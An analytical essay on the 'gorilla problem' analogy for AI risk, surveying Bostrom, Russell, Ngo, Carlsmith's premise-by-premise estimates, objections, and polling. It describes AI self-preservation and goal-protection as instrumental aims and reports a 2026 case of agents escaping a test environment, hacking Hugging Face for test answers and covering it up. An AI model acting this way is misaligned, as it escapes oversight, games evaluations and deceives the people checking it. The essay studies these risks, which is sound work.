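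The answer depends on how intelligence is defined. Brock cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines it as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Chollet doesn't think good performance at a task is enough to show intelligence, because a system may perform well thanks to training and prior knowledge but be bad at learning anything new. Brock contrasts this with a paper in which Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. A machine could do well by one of these definitions and badly by the other.

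Brock's objection has less force against claims about a superintelligence in Bostrom's strict sense, a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Such a machine would exceed people in whichever abilities bring power, so nobody needs to know in advance which those are. The objection is much stronger against arguments based on today's models, or on a machine that beats people at some things and not at others.

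AI models in late 2026 are much better at some tasks than others. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models' abilities at work relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's original tasks were doubling every four months, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*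 (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that the models struggled with open-ended tasks.

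Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks its employees do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), written after an earlier round of these tests, discusses why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often cover only what is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools teach students to the SAT. Chollet has a very similar worry about training.

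In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found an even larger gap inside the AI companies. He compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times the length OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times the length Google measured in its own.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the skill. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out dealing with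 other people and with the physical world. To gain power, those are two of the things a machine would most need to do well or get people to do for it.

Carlsmith responds to the general worry that intelligence varies in too many ways to be compared. He says houses also vary in many ways, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. That seems right when one house is better in nearly every way. It doesn't help much when one has the better roof and the other the better kitchen, which is closer to how people and AI models compared in late 2026.

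His own argument about AI risk avoids much of the difficulty because it doesn't depend on general intelligence. He asks whether a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. This specifies what is being ranked, as Brock demands. It also makes the weak results on judgement matter more than they would in an overall average, since choosing a research direction or a political strategy is largely a matter of judgement. METR's trend gives little reason to think this weakness will last, but doesn't show that it will go away, because the horizons come mostly from tasks with checkable answers.

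Ability at these tasks would still have to turn into power. A model that plans well has no influence until somebody acts on its plans or gives it an account, a budget or a job. Companies, courts and governments usually change how they work much more slowly than developers release new models, and Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark successes. This gives people time that the gorillas never had, but it may not keep them in charge, because institutions that hand over work slowly can still end up unable to do without the machines.

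Butterick thinks the whole discussion of intelligence is a distraction. He writes that he meets people more intelligent than himself all the time in his work and isn't afraid of them. He fears something that could turn people into domesticated animals, and he sees no reason why it would have to be intelligent. He expects it to be "brutally stupid", like a rogue advertising network that controls people by changing what they read and believe. He therefore proposes to define artificial general intelligence by its effect, as any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans.

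That definition makes it automatically true that such a machine could dominate people, leaving only the question of whether one will ever exist. His example of advertising systems is more useful than his definition. These systems already influence what many people read and buy, without being good at much else. But he also compares the machine to a tornado, which feels nothing about the houses it destroys. Like the Devonian plants, a tornado can do great damage without controlling anything, so it is a bad model for human power over gorillas.

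## How later arguments get from dependence to danger

Dependence can be good for the weaker party, as it now is for the mountain gorillas. An argument that dependence will lead to catastrophe therefore needs a further claim about what the stronger party will do, usually based on its goals. Bostrom does not make that claim in the gorilla sentence but argues for it elsewhere. Most later writers who use the comparison include the claim in the argument itself, though they disagree about where bad goals would come from.

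### Badly specified objectives

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. He thinks gorillas would view the result very negatively, because their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The corresponding question for humans, which he calls the gorilla problem, is whether they can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence.

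The biology is a little loose, since those apes were our ancestors as well as the gorillas', and no gorilla ever made a human. But the change brings the comparison closer to AI, where people would be the makers. It also adds a judgement that Bostrom left out, that the gorillas have done badly, which is easier to believe of Grauer's gorillas than of mountain gorillas. Autonomy also doesn't require supremacy, since a small country beside a large one may still run most of its own affairs. Gorillas have neither, so we can't learn from the comparison whether people might lose one and keep the other.

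Russell considers not building the machines. If we had only a vague fear of superintelligence to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to ban general-purpose, human-level AI. He recoils from a ban, as he says most AI researchers do, and thinks it very unlikely. If a ban is the only solution to the gorilla problem, he concludes, "it isn't going to be solved". He expects companies and governments to keep pursuing human-level AI because it would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars. Much of the research is mathematics on whiteboards, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. Work on harmless tools, such as programs for medical diagnosis, often produces general techniques too.

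He therefore asks what would make a more intelligent machine dangerous, and answers that the danger lies in the objectives people give it. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Similarly, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours, because that would be the fastest way to run the medical trials.

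*If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) gives the simplest version of the added premise. Russell writes that a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly are enough to "assure catastrophe". The machine doesn't need to be conscious or come up with its own objectives. "Assure" is too strong, because many incomplete instructions do little damage, and people might notice the mistake in time. Since Russell traces the danger to badly specified preferences, he wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, an option the gorillas' ancestors didn't have.

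Depending on a superintelligence could be dangerous even if its goals are good. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, which treats "the gorilla problem" as another name for the problem of controlling AI, also lists error and sabotage as risks. The superintelligence could miscalculate, or somebody could hack it.

### Agents with goals of their own

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls his version the second species argument. If AIs become better than people at the tasks by which people keep control of the world, and "don't want to obey us", humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

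1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that the AIs will aim at outcomes people don't want, at the expense of what people do want.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

The history of humans and gorillas is some evidence that the fourth would follow from the other three, but it is no evidence for the second or the third. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and do nothing but answer questions. Humans have a strong drive to survive and prosper as well as large brains, and a species of highly intelligent apes with no interest in its own future would probably have left the gorillas' forests alone.

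Ngo also explains differently how goals go wrong. In Russell's examples, people state the wrong objective and the machine pursues it faithfully. Ngo thinks developers training an AI for a wide range of new tasks should treat the training objective as a tool for shaping the system's goals, rather than as a description of what they themselves want. A developer could then choose a faultless objective and still get a system with a different goal, much as evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. This makes the problem harder, because more careful wording would not be enough to solve it.

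### Putting numbers on the steps

Carlsmith, who finds the comparison between species only suggestive, replaces it with an argument in six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all concern the period up to 2070.

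| Premise | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
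| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That estimate has no deadline and covers more than power-seeking machines, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

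Separate premises make it easier to see what people disagree about. Someone in late 2026 who regards the first two as settled can set them to 100%, and the probabilities of the other four then multiply to about 10%. The largest remaining doubts are about the third and the fifth, and the gorilla analogy is relevant only to the fifth, which is whether machines that sought power over people would get it. Carlsmith treats harm separately in the sixth premise, leaving a 5% chance that even permanent disempowerment would not be a catastrophe. He thinks that sharing power with AIs may eventually be the right path for humanity, but he wants to avoid machines forcing it on people who never chose it.

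He does find the ape comparison useful for one point. No single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are still disempowered. Similarly, many competing AIs could disempower people even if none of them ruled the others. Bostrom's sentence mentions only a single superintelligence, but this argument doesn't require one.

Carlsmith is also more open than Russell was to not building the machines. In a comment under his 2025 post, he supported "the right kind" of global prohibition on superintelligence until people understand much better how to develop it safely.

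### Leaving the goals out

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, sets out the comparison as the following formal argument. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities. So if another "species" has abilities superior to ours, it will dominate us in the same way. AI will essentially be such a species, and therefore it will dominate humans.

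This goes well beyond Bostrom's sentence. He wrote about what would follow if people built a superintelligence, whereas the third step here is an unconditional prediction that AI will be superior. He wrote that our fate would depend on the machine's actions, whereas "dominate" suggests that the machine would also impose its will on us. A longer version on the AI Impacts wiki goes further and concludes that humans will lose control over the future and that "the future will lose most of its value". Neither version includes a premise about what the AI would want, so neither shows that the outcome would be bad.

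AI Impacts lists objections under each argument and doesn't present the second species argument as proof. It puts the missing premise in a separate entry on "competent non-aligned agents", in which people fail to give AI agents goals compatible with human welfare. It names Ngo among those who have discussed the second species argument favourably, but his four premises are closer to the entry about agents. A good reply to the formal version may therefore not answer his argument.

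The wiki also quotes two even shorter versions. In 2024 Carlsmith reduced the argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". He called the logic very far from airtight, but said he often uses it when he has only two sentences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, included a motive that Carlsmith left out, writing that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be.

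### Would a stronger party destroy a weaker one?

AI Impacts itself raises the objection that differences in power don't necessarily lead to extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones, but they don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dependence must end in extinction. It has less force against Carlsmith, whose argument requires only permanent disempowerment. Colonial rule also did enormous harm to peoples who survived it. More hopefully, the colonies regained their independence, but they could do so because their people were just as capable as their rulers and could learn the same techniques, organise, find allies and make occupation too expensive. Gorillas can do none of this, and people could do it against a superintelligence only if the gap in ability stayed small enough.

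A broader objection from biology is that creatures with conflicting interests often settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and probably keep other predators away. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people hardly ever think about plankton. Greater capability would make it easier for a machine to destroy humanity, but also to avoid people or trade with them, so capability alone is no reason to expect the worst.

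That last step seems right, and it amounts to saying that everything depends on the machine's goals. The examples are less reassuring when one side has nearly all the power. Avoidance usually works because a fight would hurt both sides. Jellyfish sting, and a rival gang shoots back, but gorillas can't deter loggers this way. Indifference is safe for plankton because people rarely want the water they live in, but it has been terrible for gorillas because people want their forests for charcoal and farmland. Counting peaceful relationships between species therefore doesn't help much, because the relevant cases are those in which the stronger side wants something the weaker side needs.

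Cooperation can survive a large difference in power. People protect honeybees because they need pollinators, and communities near Bwindi have reason to protect gorillas because tourists pay to see them. But the stronger side sets the terms and can change them once it finds a substitute for what the weaker side provides. Being useful also doesn't guarantee good treatment. People keep billions of chickens because they are useful, and most of them live in poor conditions. Humans would start from a better position than any of these animals, since they can talk, make agreements and offer skilled work. How long that advantage lasted would depend on how long the machines needed something people could provide.

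### Do machines need a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the idea that AIs would want power. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes him as saying that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. If they are right, the comparison with humans is misleading, because evolution gave humans ambitions that an engineer could leave out of an AI.

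Russell replies that a machine would acquire such aims anyway, as means to whatever objective it had. It would avoid being switched off because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". Transpolitica compares such aims to the desire for money, which nearly everyone can use more of, whatever they want from life. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal would do better with more computing power, more security and protection against anyone changing its goals.

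The gorilla case somewhat supports this reply, since few of the people who cleared the gorillas' forests wanted to dominate apes. A machine could likewise take control of things that people need without having an alpha-male psychology.

But Russell overstates the point when he says that these aims will follow from "any objective". Power takes time and effort to get, and people may punish a machine that tries. A system built to translate one document and then stop would gain little from a second data centre. Most people could use more money, but very few rob banks, partly because they care about other things and partly because they would probably get caught. Carlsmith makes the more careful claim that agents have these incentives by default if they are strategic enough and plan in suitable ways. He also thinks that training systems hard against any power-seeking their developers can observe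 might do much to prevent the problem. LeCun is wrong if he means that nobody needs to worry unless an engineer deliberately adds a desire for power. He may still be right that developers can build very capable systems that don't seek power.

### What persuades people

AI Impacts also tested how these arguments affect the public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One argument, a control, said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

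In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3%, from a starting average of 24%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to develop dangerous technologies. The second species argument came in the next group, with the two other arguments about new agents. Every argument, including the control, had an average compellingness rating between 2 and 3. The control was rated third most compelling of the eleven, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people found any real reason to worry.

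Listing counterarguments under each argument reversed the effect. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in eighty tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds of this "small and scrappy poll", as the organisation calls it, had different participants, so other differences may have contributed. But many readers evidently gave more weight to a short list of objections than to the argument above it.

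### A use from 2026

In *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, Cocke (2026) uses Bostrom's passage to argue for regulating the most advanced AI models and slowing their development. He writes that if people decided to annihilate gorillas, the apes would stand no chance against human intelligence and coordination. He takes this as a warning against creating an AI more powerful than we are. He thinks people may already be on the way to the gorillas' position, citing OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

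The gorilla analogy shows only what people could do to gorillas if they chose. Cocke cites events of 2026 as evidence about what machines might choose. In July, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment, hacked into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to find the answers to a test, and then tried to cover it up. This incident is much better evidence for the missing premise than the gorilla analogy is. The agents had a narrow goal and broke into someone else's computers because doing so helped them reach it, which is the pattern Russell describes, though it is still a long way from seeking power over humanity.

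Cocke wants a worldwide agreement like the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, and he would threaten or remove tariffs to bring China into it. But part of his case is that a heartbroken teenager in 2029 might use a chatbot to design contagious viruses. The gorilla analogy doesn't apply to this danger, because the chatbot would need neither its own goals nor power over anyone.
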